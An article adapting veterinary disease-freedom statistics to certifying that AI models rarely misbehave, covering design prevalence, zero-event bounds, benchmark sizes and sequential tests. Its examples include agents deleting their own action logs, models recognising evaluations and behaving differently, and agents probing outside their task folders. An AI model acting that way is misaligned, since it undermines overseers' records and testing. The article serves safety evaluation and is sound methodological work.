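# Statistical methods for certifying that a model lacks a rare dangerous behaviour

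## What it means to certify that a behaviour is absent

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model for behaviour that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or, if the model is an agent (a model that acts through software tools), switching off the log that records its own actions. Often the testers find nothing. Someone then has to decide how strong this evidence is, because tests can find nothing both when the behaviour is absent and when it is rare. Statistical certification is an attempt to quantify how rare the behaviour would have to be to escape the tests, how likely the tests were to catch it at a given rate, and how probable its absence is given that they found nothing.

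Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what can be concluded from a typical clean result. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts designed to provoke it, then, with 95% confidence, its rate of harmful output on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bound is informative, but a product that handles a million such prompts a day could meet it and still produce harmful output 5,700 times a day.

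*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains why veterinary authorities gave up on proving absence outright. Absolute proof that a country's cattle are free of an infection would require testing every animal at the same time with a test that never errs. No such test exists, and nobody can test every animal. Countries still need to trade cattle, so epidemiologists replaced proof with a claim that has a stated chance of being wrong.

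Once a population is large, the sample needed to detect a problem at a given rate barely depends on the population's size. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agriculture department's animal health service, gives an example in which the testing protocol catches 86% of infected animals. A sample of 33 animals is then enough to detect a disease that affects 10% of a herd, whether the herd has 1,000 animals or 100,000. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment "an evidence-of-absence problem" and argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, since its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. That is true, but the number of inputs does not by itself make a model harder to certify than a herd.

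Drawing the sample is the harder problem. A vet can pick animals from a barn at random, but a tester can't pick at random from the contexts a model will meet next month. A *context* is everything the model has to go on before it acts: the prompt, the conversation so far, the tools and the setting. The mix of contexts that a model meets in real use is its *deployment distribution*. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the behaviour's rate in deployment unless something links the two. The behaviour could occur only in contexts that users supply constantly but the test almost never includes.

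### The vocabulary

Certifying that a behaviour is absent starts with a *case definition*, the written rule for what counts as an instance of it. Bovine viral diarrhoea, a viral disease of cattle, shows why the wording matters. Persistently infected animals shed huge amounts of virus and produce no antibodies, while transiently infected animals shed virus for a few weeks and then carry antibodies for years. A cow that has recovered from a transient infection is a case if the rule is "has ever had the infection", but not if it is "sheds virus now". For a model, the rule might be that the agent disables, edits or deletes the log of its actions without an instruction to do so. The rule also has to cover whether an attempt counts if the software blocks it. Somebody has to decide this before the testing starts, or people will drift towards whichever answer suits the results.

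The *unit* is the thing that either is or is not a case. In animal health it can be a cow or a herd, and *Animal health surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the World Organisation for Animal Health's code, also allows a pen or all the animals in a village. For a model, the natural unit is a single run, meaning one context and the response or completed task it produced. Developers do not always keep to one unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but counted prompts. Users receive responses, and the rate of harm per response cannot be worked out from the published figures.

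*Design prevalence*, written P\*, is the rate at which testers assume the behaviour occurs, if it occurs at all, when they calculate whether their tests would have found it. It is a benchmark, not an estimate of the true rate. A vet might set it at 10% of the animals in a herd, and someone testing a model might set it at one run in 10,000. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* (2021), on a brain disease of sheep and goats, explains that with a design prevalence of 10% and no cases found, up to 10% of the population could still have the infection.

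*Test sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the test flags a case that is present. An antibody test has poor sensitivity for persistently infected cattle, the animals that spread the virus most. APHIS applies sensitivity to the whole protocol, so a spoiled blood sample, a misread result or a weak laboratory test can all lower it. With a model, the test includes the *grader* (the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output meets the case definition) and the record the grader works from. A grader that reads only the agent's final message will miss that the agent deleted a log halfway through the task.

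*Test specificity* (Sp) is the probability that the test passes a unit that is free of the problem. The recovered cow with antibodies is a false positive if the definition is "sheds virus now". An agent that clears old logs because the user asked it to would be another, if the grader flagged it. Disease-freedom calculations usually set specificity at 100%, because a positive result leads to further tests that confirm it or rule it out. APHIS warns that a protocol strict enough to remove nearly all false positives will also reject some true cases. A human reviewer who dismisses every ambiguous transcript will also dismiss some true cases.

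All of this determines *surveillance sensitivity* (SSe), the probability that all the testing together would find at least one case if cases occurred at the design prevalence. WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* calls the same quantity "confidence" and notes that it depends on the assumed prevalence. The 33 animals above give about 95% at a design prevalence of 10%. If the grader misses nothing and the prompts behave as independent draws, Kaur's 520 prompts give 99.5% at a design prevalence of one in 100, about 41% at one in 1,000 and 5% at one in 10,000. A claim to have "tested with 95% confidence" is therefore incomplete unless it states the design prevalence (P\*).

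People want to know the *probability of freedom*, which is the probability, given that the tests found nothing, that the behaviour is not present at or above the design prevalence. Calculating it also requires the prior probability that the behaviour was present at that level. If a survey has a surveillance sensitivity of 95% and the country was as likely as not to be infected, a clean survey brings the probability of freedom to about 95%. If a model's predecessor had the behaviour and everyone thought the new model was 90% likely to have it too, equally sensitive testing that found nothing would bring the probability of freedom to only about 69%. The prior, which is a degree of belief about the whole country, is easy to confuse with the design prevalence, which is a share of animals. In a table in Meletis and colleagues' review, one appears where the other belongs.

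### Presumed present

Ordinary significance tests start from the assumption that there is no effect and check whether the data contradict it. Certifying absence requires the opposite starting assumption, that the behaviour is present. If a tester instead assumes the behaviour is absent, running ten prompts and seeing nothing gives no reason to reject that assumption, and the fewer prompts the tester runs, the less likely the assumption is to be rejected.

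Epidemiologists therefore reverse the hypotheses. Meletis and colleagues take the formulation from Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014), in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*. With π for the true prevalence, it reads:

- Null hypothesis: π ≥ P\* (the disease is present at the design prevalence or above).
- Alternative: π < P\*.

In research on human parasites, such as *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* (2018), the population is assumed to be infected until the data make that hard to believe. If we likewise assume that a model has the dangerous behaviour, ten clean prompts are almost no evidence against that assumption, because a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs would pass all ten about 99% of the time.

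The serious mistake under this scheme is to reject the null when it is true, which means declaring a population free of disease when prevalence is P\* or higher. The chance of this is at most 1 − SSe, so a standard requiring 95% surveillance sensitivity allows up to a 5% chance of false certification. The opposite mistake is to withhold the certificate when prevalence is below P\*, usually because too little testing was done. That burden falls on whoever wants the certificate, which seems right when a missed case does far more damage than a delay.

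If every test is negative, one may conclude that prevalence is below the threshold, but a single positive test does not justify concluding that prevalence is above it, as the European Food Safety Authority notes in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* (2023). For example, one confirmed log deletion in 100,000 runs is no evidence that the rate exceeds one in 10,000, though it does disprove any claim that the model never deletes its logs.

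Statistical tests can thus show that a behaviour is rarer than P\*, but not that it is absent. Veterinarians can infer absence because infections spread, which lets them choose P\* low enough that an infection, if present at all, would have reached it. A model's behaviour does not spread from one run to the next, so its rate can stay at one in a million indefinitely. Certifying that the behaviour is absent therefore requires an argument from outside the test results.

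### From herds to models

The table sets the main parts of the veterinary picture beside their nearest counterparts, and notes where each match is loose.

| In cattle | For a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | One version of the model, with all the runs it will make in deployment | A herd has a fixed list of members; future runs have none |
| Animal | A single run | A vet can test the same cow again; the same context may produce a different output next time |
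| Diagnostic test | The test setting, the record of the run and the grader | Infection does not hide from a needle; a model may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Risk group (say, herds that buy in many animals) | A class of contexts where the behaviour is likelier, such as long tasks with access to passwords | Past outbreaks show which herds are at risk; for a new behaviour the risk groups are partly guesswork |
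| Import of infection | Retraining, a new tool, new instructions from the developer, a new kind of user | A border has inspectors; a small update may change behaviour in ways its makers did not intend |

The third row weakens the analogy most. Epidemiologists can measure a test's sensitivity on animals known to have the infection and then use that figure in the field. Kaur recommends the same for models, using a *positive control*, a model known to have the behaviour. But if the model under test recognises the evaluation and the control did not, the measured sensitivity is too high, and the formula overstates how strongly a clean result supports absence.

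### How the methods grew

The first work on the problem, some forty years ago, was about how many animals to sample for an infection. It assumed that the test was perfect and that every animal was equally likely to be infected. Changes in international trade rules later made such surveys more important. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, wrote that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". They gave a formula for imperfect tests and finite populations, and a program, FreeCalc, to calculate it. Other researchers accounted for the clustering of infected animals within farms.

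These methods applied to properly designed surveys. Authorities also had slaughterhouse inspections, farmers' reports and other evidence that didn't come from random sampling, and they could only weigh it by judgement. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) included this evidence in the calculation by using *scenario trees*, diagrams of the steps from the disease being present to somebody detecting it, with a probability on every branch. Meletis and colleagues describe the scenario tree as the current reference method. By 2011 its developers were also applying it to pest eradication (Cameron and Martin, 2011, *Application of techniques for the quantitative analysis of complex surveillance systems*).

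Once different kinds of evidence could produce the same kind of number, regulators could set requirements for that number instead of for the evidence. One Health EJP's *Combined report for all subtasks within the development of output-based metrics* (2022), from a European research partnership on animal and human health, distinguishes input-based from output-based standards. An *input-based standard* prescribes surveillance activities, such as which animals to test, which test to use and how often. An *output-based standard* prescribes what the surveillance must achieve, such as 95% confidence of detecting the disease at a stated design prevalence, but not how to achieve it. A rule that made developers run three named benchmarks and forty hours of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) would be input-based. A rule that made them show, with 95% confidence, that an agent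 tampers with its logs in fewer than one run in 10,000 would be output-based.

The second kind looks better for models, since a fixed list of benchmarks goes stale and leaves unclear what passing them establishes. But its final figure is only as reliable as the sensitivities used to calculate it, which often come from expert opinion. Meletis and colleagues concede that errors in these sensitivities may be impossible to detect, because one missed outbreak is always compatible with a surveillance sensitivity below 100%. A developer with an incentive to be optimistic would have plenty of room to overstate them.

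AI companies also mostly do not yet publish the data needed for such a certification. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one measure for which the developer gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials.

### What AI research has taken up so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full method to a language model, from case definition and design prevalence through measured sensitivity and a scenario tree to a probability of freedom. Several studies use one part of it. Kaur provides a reporting template and the arithmetic for clean results. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* used the reversed null as early as 2024, in an audit of language models that pick out reportable tumours from pathology reports. The auditors assumed that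 the models and human experts differed by at least a set margin, then tested whether the data could reject that assumption.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, take the most similar approach. After each test run, their algorithm updates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold, and the guarantee holds even though the bound is checked after every run. Here too the null hypothesis normally begins as true and becomes false as testing uncovers the failures. However, they bound the total probability of all unseen kinds of failure, whereas a disease certificate covers one named disease and nothing outside its case definition.

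A few recent papers use the term "AI epidemiology" or borrow epidemiological designs, but they draw on a different part of the discipline. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording experts' interactions with AI systems in eight standard fields, so that institutions can see which kinds of output tend to go wrong. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, adapt the cohort study, the design that helped link smoking to heart disease and cancer. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each and recorded "probing", in which an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system outside its task folder. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%). The odds of probing were about twice as high once an agent had opened files it did not need (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). A cohort study is a good way to learn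 what is associated with a behaviour this common, but it needs events to count, and there would have been no odds to compare if none of the 200 agents had probed.

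## Choosing how rare is rare enough

For many cattle diseases, legislators have already chosen the design prevalence. One example is brucellosis, a bacterial infection that makes cows abort and can reach people through raw-milk cheese. Under the EU rules on EUR-Lex, a country can call its cattle free of brucellosis only if it has had no confirmed case for three years and at least 99.8% of herds, holding at least 99.9% of the cattle, have kept their free status throughout those years. For at least the next two years, the country must run annual surveillance that would detect the infection with 95% confidence if it were present in 0.2% of herds or 0.1% of cattle. A shared figure lets a buyer in one country rely on a certificate from another.

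A country that detects brucellosis only when 0.2% of its herds are infected is too late to keep its disease-free status and its access to markets, and must also pay to clear the infection. Hénaux and Calavas (2017), in *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*, therefore set out to assess the French system at 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds, to leave a safety margin. They also compared programmes at 0.01%, or about 20 of France's 185,000 herds. Even that few infected herds would cost several million euros to deal with. Two outbreaks in 2012 had cost €1.7 million.

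Surveillance costs more when the design prevalence is lower. The existing French programme combined compulsory reporting of abortions, yearly herd tests and checks on purchased animals, at €14.9 million a year. In the model, its surveillance sensitivity was almost 100% at a design prevalence of 0.05%, 98.6% at 0.02% and 91% at 0.01%. Hénaux and Calavas also modelled 19 cheaper programmes. The cheapest with an average sensitivity of at least 95% costs €2.3 million at 0.05%, €4.6 million at 0.02% and €5.8 million at 0.01%. There is a lot of uncertainty around these averages, but they show that P\* has to be fixed before anyone can decide which programme is good enough.

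The safety margin applies directly to models. If a developer would withdraw an agent that deleted its logs in one run in 10,000, testing at a design prevalence of one in 10,000 is a mistake, since an agent just under the limit can pass. Testing at one in 100,000 would leave some margin.

The other source of the number is biology. WOAH's *Aquatic Animal Disease Surveillance* (2024), the World Organisation for Animal Health's chapter on farmed and wild aquatic animals, sets P\* among individual animals at the lowest prevalence expected if the infection had become established. This is 1% to 5% for an infection that spreads slowly or arrived recently, and over 5% for one that spreads easily and persists. Without reliable information, the default is 2%. Diseases that are transient or less contagious need a lower figure.

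The EU's rules assume much higher rates for infections within a single herd. For Aujeszky's disease, a viral disease of pigs, the national survey must be able to detect infection if 0.2% of herds have it, but testing within each herd need only detect antibodies if 20% of the pigs have them. For bovine viral diarrhoea, one permitted way to show that a herd is free assumes that half the animals in an infected herd would have antibodies. At that rate, five negative animals are good evidence, because five animals from a herd that was half positive would all test negative only about 3% of the time.

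### Diseases that never quite reach zero

In 2013, the EU replaced "free" with "negligible risk" in its rules on classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, attribute the change to the disease's long incubation period, the lack of a test for live animals, and genetic differences in susceptibility. To qualify as negligible risk, a country must, for at least seven years, test enough animals each year to have 95% confidence of detecting scrapie if its prevalence is above 0.1%, and must find no cases.

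Slovenia's testing met that standard in every year from 2016 to 2023, provided the test catches at least 90% of infected animals. Nobody knows whether it does on real farms. The EU aligned its criteria for "negligible risk" with WOAH's criteria for a "scrapie-free country", so much the same evidence supports either label. The EU's wording is more honest. A developer could similarly write "negligible risk of log deletion, tested at one run in 100,000", which is a much weaker claim than "does not delete its logs".

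Mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) is a harder case and a closer match for AI. Classical BSE spreads mainly through contaminated feed, so a country can stop it by controlling feed. WOAH's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (2023) assumes that the atypical form arises spontaneously, at a very low rate, in any cattle population, which means no import ban or cull could eliminate it.

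WOAH dealt with the problem by leaving atypical BSE out of the definition it used to rank countries by BSE risk. It later stopped requiring countries to report atypical BSE, noting that the only evidence for possible recirculation of infectious material was experimental. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1396* (2016) provided that one of the BSE prohibitions would stay in force even after every member state had negligible-risk status, because atypical cases would still occur.

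A developer could also change its definition of failure so that a rare event no longer counts, but it would need a good argument that each event does little harm. For log deletion, the developer would do better to follow the EU's example and keep a permanent safeguard, such as a second copy of the log that the agent cannot reach.

### Why a clean result says less about a model

A vet can infer "probably absent" from "rarer than P\*" only if the infection has had time to spread. WOAH therefore requires protective measures to be in place for at least a year before the survey starts, so that any infection that arrived before the measures should have reached the design prevalence by then. The wait is longer for diseases whose biology makes them spread more slowly.

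The inference can fail even for animals. In the two French outbreaks of 2012, brucellosis was present in about one herd in 90,000, far below both 0.2% and any prevalence at which Hénaux and Calavas assessed the system. When good controls keep a disease from spreading, there is no longer a reason to expect its prevalence to reach P\*.

A model's misbehaviour does not spread from run to run, so there is no reason to expect its rate, if it isn't zero, to be above the chosen threshold, P\*. A clean result at P\* = 1/10,000 rules out rates of one in 10,000 and above with 95% confidence. It is only weak evidence against a rate of one in a million, since a model with that rate would pass the same test about 97% of the time.

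A serious objection to this is that software failures are often systematic. The agent might never delete its logs in ordinary work but nearly always do so when the disk is full and the user has told it to finish at any cost. The rate in that context would be high, like the antibody rate in an infected herd, so a handful of runs there would expose the behaviour. WOAH notes that infections also usually cluster rather than spread evenly through a population, and the two-level figure for Aujeszky's disease is one way to allow for that.

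Testing suspicious contexts is valuable, as the objection says, but that does not set a minimum for the overall failure rate. That rate is roughly the share of contexts in which the failure can occur, multiplied by how often it occurs in them. If the agent deletes its logs half the time, but only in one context in ten million, it deletes them in one run in 20 million. Vets can sample herds from a register, but there is no register of contexts, so a tester may never try the one where the failure occurs. The objection works best for an agent with a narrow job, say 40 types of task inside one company, where someone can list the contexts and test each one.

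Rates within a context can be tiny as well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%. For many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was above zero but far too low to show up in one or ten tries.

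An automatic grader scored those answers, so some of them may have been harmless. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of safe requests look unsafe after 10,000 tries each. The error rate cannot have been that high for every model, though, because only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Testing one prompt thoroughly therefore reveals little about similarly worded prompts, which makes it hard to say where one "context" ends and the next begins.

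### What a rate means at scale

Without a biological minimum, P\* for a model has to be based on how much harm people will accept and how much they use the model. Angell and colleagues point out that users query language models billions of times a day. At one billion replies a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 events a day. A rate of about 0.003%, a threshold that OpenAI has used with evidence from real use, would mean 30,000.

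A single user's exposure is quite different. The table is based on the assumptions that each user receives 20 replies a day, or 7,300 a year, and that the behaviour is equally likely in every reply.

| Rate per reply | Events a day at one billion replies | Chance that a given user meets it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 14 |
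| 1 in 10 million | 100 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | about 1 in 137,000 |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood. Ten thousand events a day could happen to 10,000 different people each day, or to the same 10,000 people every day because they all use one unusual tool. The rate per reply is the same in both cases. If the harm comes from repeated exposure, as it might when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions, P\* should be a share of users, and the tests have to follow whole histories of use instead of isolated replies.

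For agents, a rate per hour of work is more useful than a rate per run, because a run can be a one-line answer or a task that takes all day. Suppose that an agent deletes its logs once per 1,000 hours of work. If the risk is the same in every hour, a ten-minute task carries a risk of about one in 6,000 and a 24-hour task a risk of about 2.4%. Ten thousand such agents working around the clock would delete logs 240 times a day. If a developer certifies a rate per run on ten-minute tasks and then sells the agent for day-long ones, the certified rate doesn't apply to the longer tasks, even if the hourly rate is constant. The hourly rate may well vary, since some opportunities for misbehaviour arise only late in a long task.

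For the worst behaviours, even one event is unacceptable, so the claim must limit the chance that one ever happens while the model is in service. A model that gives a billion replies a day gives 365 billion in a year. Keeping the chance of any event in that year below 1% requires a rate below about one in 36 trillion. To show this with 95% confidence by random sampling, a tester needs about 3/P\* clean replies, which here is 110 trillion, or 300 times as many as the model will give in the year. That factor of 300 is the same however many replies the model gives. Random testing before release therefore cannot certify such a claim, which needs other evidence, such as evidence that a safeguard makes the event impossible or stops it from doing harm.

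### Tolerable rates in AI rules and company frameworks

AI regulation has no equivalent of the 99.8% rule. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets no tolerable rate for any dangerous behaviour. Developers who sign it commit to defining measurable risk tiers, mainly by the model's capabilities, and to justifying why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin, the size of which they choose themselves.

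The main company frameworks of 2025 took a similar approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. None stated how often a deployed model may misbehave.

xAI did give numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set two conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they do not believe. Nobody would call one in two rare. The figure of one in 20 is a rate within one class of contexts, like the 20% of pigs in an infected herd, so the number of harmful answers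 depends on how many people ask. If one prompt in a million is a restricted query, a model at the limit that gives a billion replies a day would answer about 50 of them a day. Someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer, if each attempt were independent.

Still, outsiders can criticise a published limit and test models against it. Without one, the developer picks P\* itself and can set it high enough that the tests it has already run look sufficient.

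## Clean results on a random sample

Once a developer has settled on P\*, the most direct test is to draw contexts at random from the deployment distribution, run the model once in each and grade the results. Suppose that the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, that no run influences another and that the grader makes no mistakes. A single run is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n runs are clean with probability

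(1 − p)^n

At p = P\*, this is the chance that a model exactly at the limit passes, so the surveillance sensitivity is 1 − (1 − P\*)^n. To reach 95%, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − P\*). The top of that fraction is −2.996 and, when P\* is small, the bottom is almost exactly −P\*, so the tester needs about 3/P\* runs. (A grader that catches only half the cases doubles the number.)

The last two columns of the table show how often a model with each event rate would produce no events in 520 or 2,100 runs, the sizes of the published test suites AdvBench and SafetyBench.

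| Rate (P\*) | Clean runs for 95% sensitivity | Clean runs for 99% | Chance of passing 520 runs | Chance of passing 2,100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, but ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

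Solving the same formula for the rate gives an upper limit after n clean runs. The largest rate that would have produced a clean result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. After thirty operations without a complication, for example, the upper limit on the complication rate is still nearly one in ten.

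The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work when the sample contains no events. The observed rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied in this case.

The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, also works when the behaviour appears in the sample. For k events in n runs, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer events is 5%. For small rates, this is about 3.00/n with no events, 4.74/n with one and 6.30/n with two. One log deletion in 10,000 runs raises the limit from about one in 3,300 to about one in 2,100. These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at the upper end, so 520 clean prompts give a limit of 0.71% instead of the 0.57% that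 Kaur reports. Developers should state which kind they used.

A rule that tolerates no events will also fail many good models. If P\* is one in 1,000 and the model's true rate is one in 10,000, the model still has a 26% chance of at least one event in 2,995 runs. If the tester plans from the start to allow one event, the sample grows to about 4,740 runs, but the same model passes 92% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for this problem in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They applied the tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

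### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit does not tell a decision-maker how much to change their mind. Kaur approaches that question by comparing two possible rates, p and some fraction r of p. Each clean run is slightly more probable at the lower rate, and over n runs the difference compounds into a likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. Kaur mostly sets r at one half, because safety reports often claim to have halved some rate of harm. With 520 clean prompts and p at one in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. For someone who thought the two rates equally likely, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to about 44%. With p at one in 100, Λ is 0.07 and it falls to about 7%.

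If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds of the higher rate are O, release makes sense once Λ is below 1/(L × O). Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator needs Λ to be 0.01 or less, which requires 915 clean prompts at a rate of one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

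It follows that a tester with a limited budget cannot get useful evidence about sufficiently rare behaviour. If N is the largest number of independent runs the tester can afford and τ is the value that Λ has to reach, the boundary is at about

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds (τ = 0.5) only for rates above about one in 72,000. It can meet the regulator's standard of τ = 0.01 only for rates above about one in 10,900. Kaur argues that for rates below this boundary, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require a different kind of evidence.

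The algebra is sound, but the boundary depends on inputs that people can dispute. The choice of r matters little. Distinguishing a model from one that is half as bad is demanding, but comparing it with a model that never misbehaves would move the boundary by only a factor of two. N matters far more. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the cost of generating and grading 11,250 short answers at about $0.95. At that price, the 299,572 runs for a rate of one in 100,000 would cost about $25, and a large developer could easily pay even if the true price were 100 times higher. In the work on tail risks described earlier, Angell and colleagues sampled about three million answers from each model. For an agent whose tasks cost $5 each, the same number of runs as in the $25 example would cost $1.5 million, and the time needed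 to write that many realistic tasks would probably be a worse problem. A ceiling of 100,000 runs is therefore too low for a chatbot and may be far too high for an agent.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence if the higher of the two rates is above roughly one in 750. If the higher rate is one in 100, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 14 towards the lower rate. One harmful output also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would have produced about five. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, a clean result is nearly worthless as evidence against it, shifting the odds by less than 3%, while one harmful output nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

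### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to eight suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven have more than the 299 prompts needed to detect a failure rate of one in 100 with 95% probability. None has the 2,995 needed for a rate of one in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time, and would pass AdvBench 59% of the time.

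Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the smallest suite has a 15% chance of detecting the difference and the largest a 59% chance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A suite large enough to show that a model fails on fewer than one prompt in 100 may still be too small to show that it fails less often than its predecessor.

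The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, along with assumed failure rates. It does not measure how good the prompts are or whether they resemble real use. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison by arguing that developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. If anything, the results overstate how much evidence the suites provide, because the audit treats every prompt as an independent draw.

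### Stopping early and starting again

So far the tester has chosen n in advance, but in practice people decide whether to continue as the results come in. The limit is still valid if no event has occurred. A tester who planned 3,000 runs but stops after 1,000 clean ones can report the limit for 1,000, because a model with a true rate above that limit had less than a 5% chance of producing 1,000 clean runs.

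A clean batch is weaker evidence if the tester has already discarded batches that contained failures. Suppose a developer runs batches of 2,995, throws away any batch with a failure in it and certifies the model on the first clean one. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each batch, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the developer retrains the model between batches but the failure rate stays the same, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is still about 40%.

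Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, with no limit on the number of checks, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. *CELEUS* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that keep updating a confidence interval until it is narrow enough, where the true coverage may not be the advertised 95%.

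*Anytime-valid* methods fix this by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. With P\* = 1/1,000 again, suppose the tester starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is one in 10,000. Every clean run multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and every event cuts it to a tenth. The model gets its certificate if the stake reaches $20. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, they lose money on average. No betting system can make an expected profit from such bets, so the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, however often the tester looks and whenever they stop.

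With no events, that takes 3,327 runs, 11% more than the fixed test, but the tester can continue after an event. One event adds about 2,560 clean runs to the number needed, and the guarantee still holds. Statisticians call this kind of running stake an *e-process*. For any permitted error rate α, the tester may reject the null once the e-process reaches 1/α.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a related method, the sequential probability ratio test. They report that, for a model that lacks the capability, it cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantee. This saving has to be relative to larger tests that allow for an event or two, such as the one with 4,740 runs, so it does not apply to the table above. A model with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 passes any series shorter than 2,995 runs more than 5% of the time, so no method, sequential or otherwise, can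 certify that rate at 95% confidence on fewer clean runs.

Some anytime-valid methods are also impractical for rare behaviour. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, regardless of how few events have occurred. With this bound, certifying a rate below one in 1,000 on a single prompt would take about 3.4 million clean answers, roughly 1,000 times as many as the bet needs. This matters less for the much higher error rates that people tolerate in ordinary question answering.

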